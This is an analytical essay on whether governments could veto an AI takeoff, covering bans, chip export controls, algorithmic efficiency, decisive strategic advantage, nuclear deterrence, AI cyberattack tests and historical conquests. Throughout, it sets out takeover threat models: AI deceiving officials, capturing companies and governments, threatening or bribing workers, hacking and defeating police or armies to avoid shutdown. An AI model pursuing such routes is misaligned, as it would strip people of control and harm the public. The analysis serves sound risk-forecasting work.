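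Even this failure cut drinking by about a third, which would count as a success for many policies. Whether a similar cut would be enough for AI depends on how the danger grows with the number of systems. To someone worried about nuclear waste, two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so halving their number halves the problem. But AI Impacts notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case even a nearly complete ban could fail.

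Bootleggers also had an easier job than an illegal AI laboratory would have, because they could keep using an ancient recipe, whereas a takeoff requires new and better systems. A ban on training more capable models is closer to a ban on reactors than to Prohibition, since it targets large installations and hard research. Prohibition is a better comparison for a ban on models that people have already downloaded.

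The record is also short, since most of the pauses people cite have lasted about fifty years. That is useful evidence about a century-long ban but very little evidence about a thousand-year one. Secret evasion makes some pauses look more complete than they were. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the treaty banning biological weapons but kept developing them.

Some people conclude that enforcing an indefinite ban on AI would require a worldwide police state. The best reply is that force alone doesn't make an institution last for centuries. Each generation has to persuade the next that the institution is worth keeping, which is hard in a police state that even its own elite despises. A forecaster interested in the next thirty years can ignore this dispute, because a fifty-year pause would outlast the forecast.

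### After a pause ends

If governments stopped AI research for five years while chipmakers kept improving their chips, laboratories could train much larger models than before as soon as the ban ended, and progress might jump back to its old trend. People who worry about this call the unused potential a hardware overhang. If they are right, a temporary ban would only postpone a takeoff and might make it more abrupt.

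In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger looked for technologies that improved steadily, stopped improving because of an outside cause, and then recovered rapidly because of better inputs. He found no good examples in a database of 135 technologies, most with figures for cost and production over time, or in 21 case studies of technological progress.

The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once drivers put jet engines in cars, the record rose rapidly for two years, then stalled again without quite returning to the old trend. Fibre-optic cables show a clearer halt and recovery, but the halt was technical,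 because the next generation of cables needed three improvements at the same time and progress could not resume until engineers had all of them.

Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed them a year later under strict guidelines. Investors and students also move to other fields during a ban, and the students are slower to come back. A ban on AI would also take away one of the chipmakers' biggest markets, so chips would improve more slowly.

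Nuclear reactors were getting cheaper so quickly in the mid-1960s that, if the trend had continued, they would now cost about a millionth of what they do. People who want to deregulate the industry hope to make reactors ten times cheaper, but nobody expects deregulation to recover all the progress the industry missed.

The search is weaker evidence than its size suggests. A technology is informative only if something external interrupted its progress, and Heninger doesn't say how many of the 135 meet that condition. Heninger found elsewhere that individual technologies quite commonly stagnate for a time, but often for internal reasons. The American navy between the world wars came up as a possible partial match in the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, though the navies of the other great powers showed nothing similar.

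The extent of any rebound would also depend on why the ban ended. Governments that dropped a ban because war had broken out would probably restart at full speed, with the best chips available and little interest in guidelines. The history suggests that a full rebound is unlikely after an ordinary peacetime ban, but it provides little evidence about a ban ended by war.

### Chips as a point of control

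AI most resembles a nuclear reactor during the training of a frontier model. Training takes a large facility full of advanced chips, and a government with power over the few companies that make those chips can decide who gets them.

The United States extended that power in November 2026. It already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese laboratories could rent them in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, announced a rule to prevent this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the terms. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo.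 The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Some transactions with American-owned firms are exempt.

The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that the gap between the Chinese laboratory Moonshot's major releases would double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. That would be a serious delay in such a fast-moving field, but it would not stop Moonshot from releasing new models.

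The rule also came about four years after the United States first imposed broad controls on advanced chips for China, in October 2022, and the rental route stayed open in the meantime. A veto that slow could not stop a takeoff that lasts months.

The American government was not trying to stop AI either. In the same announcement, BIS promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology. The rule is good evidence that a government can deny chips to a rival's companies, but almost no evidence about whether it would deny them to its own. Restrictions at home would be technically easier in one respect, because inspectors could visit the buildings, but they would still have to work out what the chips were doing. A nuclear power station is easy to recognise early in its construction, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a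 search engine.

### Doing more with fewer chips

Control over chips is worth less if laboratories learn to manage with fewer of them. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If a given level of capability needs an amount of computation C today, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C / 6^t

If training runs stayed the same length and chips did not improve, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 2,800 two years from now, about 460 in three years and 13 in five. A government can probably keep track of 100,000 advanced chips in one place, but it has little chance of finding every group of 13.

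Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same change in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any model trained with more than that. The order is no longer in force, but some of the most capable models in the world would fall below its threshold.

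However, the sixfold figure comes from a period in which laboratories had more money, researchers and chips every year. Finding better algorithms requires experiments that run on chips, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Under a strict ban, researchers would also leave for other fields. If the yearly improvement fell from sixfold to twofold, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would still need about 3,100 after five years. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding such a large and expensive installation.

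How long a chip-based veto could last therefore depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve during the ban. Judging by past technologies, they would probably improve much more slowly. But AI may differ from reactors because AI systems can do some of the research. A small group with a capable model and a few hundred chips might keep making progress after most human researchers had left the field.

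Leading researchers have proposed limiting a model's performance instead of the resources used to train it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A laboratory could not evade such a limit by using a more efficient algorithm, because the limit would apply however few chips the training used.

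But Kaplan notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A laboratory could make its model considerably more capable at that stage without changing its pretraining loss. The promises would also be voluntary. Institutions outside the companies would have a veto only if they could check the figures and punish a laboratory that broke its promise.

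The public can also refuse to use AI, but this may not hold back the technology as it held back nuclear power. Reactor builders learned mainly by building. Until about 1970, costs fell by a steady proportion each time total capacity doubled, but the learning stopped when builders ran out of orders. An AI laboratory can keep improving its models with very few outside users by testing them internally and using them in its own research. If schools, hospitals and banks all refused to use AI, they would delay its economic effects by years, but the laboratories might slow down only when they could no longer pay for chips.

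## What it would take for AI to be physically decisive

A government's order to shut down a laboratory works as a veto only if someone can carry it out. At present that takes a few police officers and an engineer who can turn off the computers. To meet the deadliness condition, AI or the people using it would have to defeat the police, then the army, and keep doing so for as long as the takeoff lasted.

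Most of the literature discusses the higher standard of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world. The arguments about it are the most developed available, and they show what kind of lead would matter.

### How long a lead is decisive

Such an advantage is easiest to imagine in a fast takeoff, where one project gets far ahead before anyone can respond. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a slow takeoff could produce it too. He assumed a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. During and after the Industrial Revolution, he reasoned, a country with technology thirty years ahead of all others could probably have conquered them. At that faster pace, the necessary lead should shrink to between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and a front-runner might keep one for several years by hoarding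 its discoveries and using them to make more.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument, which he describes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a laboratory has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 a year, the laboratory is three years ahead. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, the rival finds 1,000 a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months.

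He compares the two projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. This represents the case where each project relies only on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the time gap becomes much smaller.

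By the same numbers, speed alone brings nobody closer to world domination. A thirty-year lead at 100 ideas a year is 3,000 ideas, and so is the three-year lead that Kokotajlo's conjecture requires at 1,000 a year. The laboratory with 300 has a tenth of what it needs at either speed. It would have to find the rest in private, which is plausible only if it does a large share of the world's research. Kokotajlo guesses that one company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He also thinks a decisive advantage is more likely this time than in the past, because leaks and spying may not speed up as much as research does.

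### Superintelligence against nuclear weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a more confident case in *Situational Awareness*. His analogy is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The US-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

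Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, to do a century of military research in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then give as large a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he thinks a lead of months might be decisive.

A country facing defeat can still threaten to destroy the winner's cities. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader in AI could remove that threat too, using better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage the weapons, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes this "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals but their nuclear deterrents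 still work. During a takeoff, a state with only subnuclear dominance could still face an ultimatum from a nuclear-armed rival.

Disarming a nuclear power would require near certainty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a standard condition for when a first strike is worth launching:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V is the value of winning, I is the up-front cost, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If D is a hundred times V and we ignore I, the strike is worth launching only if π is above 99%. If the enemy has four submarines at sea and each hides independently, the attacker must be about 99.75% sure of sinking each one, without being able to rehearse.

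*Strategic Preemption* treats the AI race as a different kind of contest because its model assumes that the first country to reach human-level AI completely dominates the others, so none can retaliate. Because the model assumes Aschenbrenner's conclusion, it cannot support it.

Scientists do not yet know whether AI will make submarines easy to find. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI study by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), presents a hypothetical scenario, rather than a forecast, in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. A century's progress would then arrive by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first patrol. AI has shown some promise in the search for materials for better magnetic sensors, but as of February 2026 it had produced no confirmed breakthroughs.

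Defenders would develop countermeasures in the meantime. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), James Fearon argues that these could defeat a disarming strike and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The defender has the easier job because only a few of its warheads need to survive. Others argue that spies would soon erase any technical lead.

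States may act on the fear of such a strike even if it could never work. A country that expects a rival to disarm it soon has a reason to bomb the rival's computing centres now. Pruet and colleagues argue that this incentive is weak if AI's advantages build up gradually and strong if they arrive abruptly. A takeoff might therefore be in most danger shortly before AI became deadly, and until then it would need a state to protect it with ordinary weapons.

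### Limited wars

Countries with superior militaries often fail to get what they want. The United States had an economy about a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's and better weapons of every kind, yet it withdrew in 2021 after twenty years of war, and the Taliban returned to power. In most wars, a government commits only part of its strength to a particular political aim and gives up when the aim no longer seems worth the lives and money. Better weapons are very well suited to driving out an army, as the coalition had to do in Kuwait during the Gulf War, but not to governing a hostile population.

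This is a good objection to the idea that superintelligence would automatically bring world domination, but a weaker one to the deadliness condition. To continue a takeoff, an AI project has to keep attackers away from its power stations, computing centres and chip factories, but it does not have to govern villages. How hard that defence is depends on how much territory those supplies come from, and today the chip industry alone spans several continents.

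Limited aims can also work in AI's favour, because opponents strong enough to destroy it may decide that the casualties would be too high. They would be less likely to hold back if they believed AI was about to end human control for good. Such a war would be closer to the world wars, in which both sides used nearly everything they had, and technology would matter more.

Armies are also slow to absorb new technology. Many of the security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed saw adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. An AI might design a better missile in a week, but people would still have to build it, train crews and rewrite the plans. The delay would be much shorter for an AI that ran its own factories and weapons.

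### AI that fights and AI that arms its owner

Aschenbrenner mainly describes AI that makes a state unbeatable. To conquer its rivals with superintelligence, a state must first pay for the research, persuade its generals to rely on the results and build what the AI designs. These are all forms of institutional support, so the deadliness condition can look like a special case of the support condition. An AI that fights for itself is a different case, because it has no treasury or army unless it acquires them.

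Being physically decisive and having institutional support are not quite the same condition, because a government might back AI wholeheartedly at home and use it to overpower foreign governments that want to stop it. But the support has to come first, so a forecaster watching for a state-led takeoff should expect to see signs of it in budgets and procurement contracts well before they appear on a battlefield.

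The state could need much less human support as the technology improves. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire. Aschenbrenner warns that a robotic army and police force, programmed to obey one leader, would remove the risk of coups and revolts. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs will not need humans. If one to five companies each ran a million copies of their few smartest systems, he said, about ten minds would decide almost everything. The only human support left might then be a president and a few dozen engineers, and it would be odd to call that the backing of society's major institutions. The deadliness condition therefore depends on institutional support early in a state-led takeoff, but much less once machines do the work of soldiers.

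A company starts in a worse position because it has no army. Kokotajlo imagines a corporation taking over the American government through technology-enhanced lobbying and activism rather than war. Usually, AIs that the corporation built or bought have already taken over the corporation itself. From the outside, a government captured this way would look like one that supports AI.

An AI could become physically deadly without institutional support only if it acquired its weapons and workers without any institution's consent. It would have to gain power by stealing, hacking or hiring, and it would start with fewer resources than any state.

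### Disabling opponents without killing them

One of the subnuclear superweapons that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe is a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. It could protect a computing centre for a while by grounding aircraft and cutting off military communications, but a long blackout would certainly kill people in hospitals.

The effects of a cyberattack are hard to sustain. Engineers repair damaged systems, and soldiers with a paper map and explosives can bring down a power line without a computer network. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay opponents than to defeat them. A six-week delay could still decide the outcome if a takeoff needed only that long to produce something much stronger.

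Persuasion might be a more lasting form of power. The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes that humanity will have lost control when AI agents outdo the best groups of people at real-world strategy, unless the agents' goals suit human interests or people can enforce limits on them. It lists the skills of outstanding generals, statesmen and chief executives: predicting what people will do, persuading them, building coalitions and planning years ahead. An agent with these skills could be clumsy at physical tasks and still get them done by paying or persuading people to do them.

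A strategist also needs resources. An agent on a laptop with no money has very little power, however clever it is. Critics of the essay add that people would have their own AI tools, so the agent would have to beat humans assisted by AI. The author accepts that these tools might keep people ahead but does not count on it, since AI agents could use most of them too.

Pruet and colleagues describe one way better planning could bring a sudden advantage. Some moves look good for several steps and turn out badly only later, such as a reorganisation of supply lines that leaves an army stranded. A planner who can look far enough ahead to see the bad outcome can set traps that a shorter-sighted opponent cannot avoid. A small improvement in foresight could therefore make a large difference if it crossed that threshold.

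Persuasion probably does not belong under the deadliness condition, because it removes people's wish to stop AI, whereas force removes their ability to. If an AI convinces a defence minister that it is harmless and she calls off an attack on it, her ministry is acting as a supporter rather than a defeated opponent for as long as she stays convinced. If she was deceived, that support could vanish when she finds out.

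Economic leverage is similar. If an AI company produced a third of a country's income, the government could still send in soldiers, but the cost might deter it. The support condition already covers this kind of dependence. Governments can also take away wealth alone fairly easily, by taxing a company, copying its products or nationalising it. Wealth turns into force when it is spent on enough weapons to stop them. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's review suggested an upper limit on the wealth required, saying that an AI that controlled more than half of world output could probably win by brute military strength. Better strategy or technology would reduce the share it needed.

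### The need for human labour

All existing software relies on people to keep it running. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* (Tivy, 2023) observes that if human culture collapsed, the software would collapse too. This dependence counts against any scenario in which an AI kills its engineers before it has robots to replace them.

If an AI lost its human suppliers, its power could fail within hours or days, because operators have to keep an electricity grid in balance from minute to minute. Its chips would last longer. If 5% of a computing centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 77% would still be working after five years. An AI with its own solar panels and batteries might therefore keep running for some time. But its computing power would shrink every year unless it could make new chips, which requires mines, chemical plants and very delicate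 machinery.

The dependence objection does not rule out AI threatening, bribing or deceiving the workers it depends on. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* describes a scenario in which people who have lost control live on as "more like pawns than players" until AI has built "replacement actuators", machines that can do the physical work. In that scenario, people may then be left without the resources they need to survive.

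Tivy describes how AI might stop depending on people, with robots staffing the mines and factories and making all of their own components. He expects people to help build this closed loop because each stage would be profitable. If he is right, AI would usually become able to fight alone only after years of commercial enthusiasm, during which institutions could still refuse to help. The objection is therefore mostly about timing, since AI's dependence gives people some protection until robots can maintain the whole supply chain, and very little afterwards.

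### Cyberattacks in late 2026

AI can already break through some defences that experts built to be hard to breach. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the British government's AI Security Institute designed with advice from the country's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike the institute's earlier tests, it had no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help on every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded.

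Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at $429, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. The institute had spent five months building and securing the network and expected it to remain a challenge for some time. As recently as April, it had reported the first success by any model on a much easier test, a small and weakly defended network.

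The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking in public use. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching or responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether the models could hide from human defenders, keep their access or do lasting damage. An AI would need to do all three to stop a government from shutting it down. The institute regards the result as a minimum and believes the models can probably do more.

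OpenAI puts both GPT-6.2 models in its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. This ability is far short of being able to paralyse a state. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes tests on real software and hardware, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top difficulty category.

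Outside the laboratory, the effects are visible but modest. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. A senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, though no large rise in attacks had yet appeared. By November the centre was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could do serious harm and still leave the army and the police able to act.

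### Drones and robots

The war in Ukraine has shown that cheap unmanned weapons can threaten much larger and more expensive ones. Pruet and colleagues note that these weapons, combined with digital operations, undermine old assumptions about how well large weapons platforms can survive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could attack command centres and nuclear forces quickly enough to endanger a country's ability to retaliate. If so, AI could weaken deterrence without any of Aschenbrenner's more exotic inventions.

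Drones that can steer themselves are still a long way from an army that needs no people. By 2025, some drones in Ukraine that lost contact with their operators could still steer to a target the operators had already chosen and attack it, but people built, charged, armed and launched those drones. An AI that seized control of such a force could do terrible damage with the drones already in the air, but it would need the ground crews' cooperation to launch more.

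AI would also need general-purpose robots. Factories had more than four million industrial robots by 2024, or roughly one for every 800 workers in the world, but most repeat a limited set of movements in a space that engineers have arranged around them. Maintaining a power station is much less predictable, since a technician may have to find a leak behind a wall or free a rusted bolt in a flooded basement. Robots meant for such varied work, including human-shaped ones, were still mostly in trials and demonstrations in 2025.

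Better AI could considerably speed up the development of more capable robots, because much of what industrial robots lack is judgement and flexibility. But manufacturers would still have to produce them in enormous numbers, and the first few million would come from factories where people do much of the work and governments can still send inspectors.

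## Whether better weapons gave their owners control in the past

If a small force with better weapons ever took over a large society against its will, an AI might be able to do the same. The usual examples are the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru and the Portuguese campaigns in the Indian Ocean, which all began within thirty years of one another. In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo used them to argue that an AI with very few resources and only somewhat more skill than its opponents might take over the world, though he warned that he was not a historian. Since the 1990s, specialists have moved towards giving the invaders' local allies a much larger role in explaining the conquests.

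### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, by Kokotajlo's count. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, puts the force at 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, may have had 200,000. Cortés talked his way into the city and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. In the summer of 1520 an uprising drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. They returned in 1521 and took the city after a siege of nearly three months.

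Almost all the soldiers in the army that took Tenochtitlan were local. Kokotajlo puts the army at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, which makes it 0.5% to 1.2% Spanish. Many of the local warriors came from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had long resisted the Aztecs. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books on the conquests and calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. One of the eight, by Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of the city as the climax of a larger Mesoamerican war, in which local states joined the Spaniards for their own political ends. The historian Matthew Restall renames the conflict the Spanish-Aztec War. In his account, according to The New York Review of Books, the Spaniards were one small faction among many, though in the end the most politically astute.

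Technology still mattered a great deal. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend argues that technology, defined to include more than weapons, was the crux. The Spaniards had steel blades and armour, crossbows and horses, but also ships, navigation instruments and printing presses. Townsend finds little evidence that the Mexicans ever took the newcomers for gods, and thinks they recognised the technical gap at once and responded intelligently. Even Restall, who rejects the idea of European superiority, names Spanish steel as a cause of the Aztec defeat, alongside disease and local rivalries, according to ICT. He thinks the long steel sword mattered more than guns or horses. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*) objects that this underrates the charging lancer, against whom the Aztecs had no effective defence.

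Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the Spaniards also had the advantage of practice in strategy and diplomacy from earlier conquests. Townsend's wider view of technology suggests a different explanation: the warriors would have had no ships. Cortés lost hundreds of men in 1520 but still had twice as many Spaniards in 1521 as he had landed with, because more kept arriving by sea. They included an expedition that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him, which he defeated and absorbed.

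Smallpox also arrived with that expedition. It spread through Tenochtitlan after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies, so Kokotajlo thinks it contributed fairly little to the victory. Even if disease had killed nine-tenths of the population, he argues, the Spaniards would still have been hopelessly outnumbered. Critics reply that when a society loses most of its people, its chain of command collapses and nobody brings in the harvest, so counting the survivors overstates its strength. But in Mexico, losses on that scale built up over the following century, and the first outbreak probably killed well under half the population.

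Disease helped the conquerors more in Peru, and it struck before they arrived. An epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor in the 1520s, and two of his sons fought a civil war over the succession. Francisco Pizarro arrived with 168 soldiers in 1532, just after one of the sons, Atahualpa, had won. Pizarro promised to come in peace, ambushed Atahualpa at their meeting and gave orders to the empire through his captive. After killing him, Pizarro ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital. The Incas were also closing the technical gap. Dyck notes that they captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The Spaniards needed forty years, until 1572, to secure the whole region.

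Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual successes, since Cortés and Pizarro took the two largest empires in the Americas and their countrymen had few failures. But the failures were worse than that suggests. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. The Maya had no single emperor to kidnap, whereas anyone who held the Inca emperor Atahualpa could issue orders through him to millions of people who were used to obeying. This is a problem for people who want one strong authority with the power to shut AI down, because an AI that captured that authority would have far less fighting to do.

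The conquests fit the argument about AI only in its more careful form, in which partial support reduces the force required. The Spaniards could not have overpowered everyone in Mexico, and nobody had offered them control of it. They won because some states helped them against others. The Tlaxcalans joined them to fight an old enemy and did not intend to bring about three centuries of Spanish rule. Kokotajlo imagines an AI takeover that begins in a similar way, as a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, which ends with the advisers in charge. A forecaster looking for signs of deep support for AI rule would find none in such a war until very late.

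### The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque's campaign is a better test of what weapons can do, because he had no help from epidemics. In 1506 he and the Portuguese king planned to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing strategic ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and relied on local allies. His ships, armour and cannon were somewhat better than his opponents', though his opponents had more guns in several battles. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Kokotajlo considers the plan complete by 1513, but that year Afonso failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and spices could still reach Egypt through the Red Sea.

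The political scientist J. C. Sharman, in *Myths of military revolution*, argues that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution mainly by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. The publisher's summary of his book *Empires of the Weak*, on the London Review Bookshop site, adds disease in the Americas and a supremacy at sea that nobody seriously contested. The deference could be humiliating. Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522, and when Portuguese merchants settled in Macau in the 1550s, they paid rent. As late as 1690, after losing a war it had started with the Mughal empire, the English East India Company had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

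Other historians think military advantages drove European expansion. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) set out this "military revolution" thesis, but the only European asset they describe as useful everywhere is the artillery fortress, which let newcomers hold what they had already acquired. Portugal, for example, held Goa until 1961. Such a fortress meets the deadliness condition locally, since nobody nearby can remove its owner by force. But the garrison at Goa did not rule India, and it lived on trade with people outside the walls.

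Before about 1800, Europeans in Africa and Asia mostly held small footholds on the coast, according to a StrategyPage review of Sharman's book. The British conquest of India, which began in earnest in the 1750s, went much further. European drill and artillery helped the East India Company defeat much larger armies. But most of the Company's soldiers were Indian, and it paid them largely with taxes from Bengal. Its early victories gave it access to local money and labour, which it used to conquer the rest of the subcontinent.

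### Guns in Japan

Tradition has it that Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths were making copies within two years, and the warlords of a long civil war bought them by the hundred. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, puts gunners at about 30% of the Japanese army that invaded Korea in 1592. That army had more than 150,000 men. The Koreans had cannon but few handguns to match the invaders'. Seoul fell within three weeks. Korean warships then attacked the Japanese supply lines, China sent an army, and by the end of 1598 the Japanese had gone home without keeping any territory.

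Japan, by contrast, became famous in arms-control circles for supposedly giving up guns. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, claimed that the Japanese stopped using firearms for more than 200 years after 1637 and went back to the sword. In a passage that the Nippon Foundation quotes, he recommended their example to people trying to control nuclear weapons. If Perrin was right, a society gave up a decisive weapon that it already had and knew how to make. In *A Giant Step Back*, a review for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, Watt (1979) enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved Perrin's further claim that a society without economic growth could be prosperous and civilised.

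Japanese historians reject the story itself. Enomoto (2018) summarises their findings in *Giving Up the Gun*. A decree of 1588 told villagers to hand over all their weapons, but officials mostly sought swords, because wearing one marked a man as a warrior. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. After the uprising of 1637–38, in which about 14,000 villagers fought an army of some 120,000, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the few surviving rebels in his domain, but his successor returned them in 1639.

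In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors who ruled them had 200, yet the warriors stayed in charge. Enomoto attributes the peace to severe punishment for private violence, each village's checks on who could have a gun, and an informal understanding that lords and protesters would not shoot at each other. Villagers sometimes took guns to protests, but fired them as signals. They generally wanted lower taxes rather than a new government, and a lord who fired on them risked losing his legitimacy.

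From 1607 the government tried to confine gunmaking to a single town and required gunsmiths to get orders approved. Output rose for a while anyway, then collapsed. Smiths in Sakai, another centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year by the end of the century, according to Galindo García. Historians disagree about why. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by the blogger lupusyonderboy, quotes Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman, who think peace made guns less relevant, and Alexander Astroth, who thinks the government deliberately ended production and innovation. Both things probably happened. The lord of Sendai also evaded the controls by secretly sending craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then setting up his own works, according to a guide from MLIT, Japan's tourism ministry.

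Japan kept its guns but let their development stall for about two centuries. It could do this because no foreign rival was threatening it. That changed in 1853, when an American squadron arrived with far better artillery. Several Japanese domains began importing modern rifles, and in 1868 two of them, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the overthrow of the government that had long controlled gunmaking. The case supports the idea that institutions can hold back a weapon when they have a monopoly on force and no outside competition, but governments that want to hold back AI have plenty of competition.

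### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons between August 1945, when it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. This was a greater advantage than any conquistador had. Yet the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and were close to winning the Chinese civil war when the American monopoly ended.

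The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Its armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million by 1947, too few to occupy the places the bombs destroyed. In 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could still have overrun much of western Europe.

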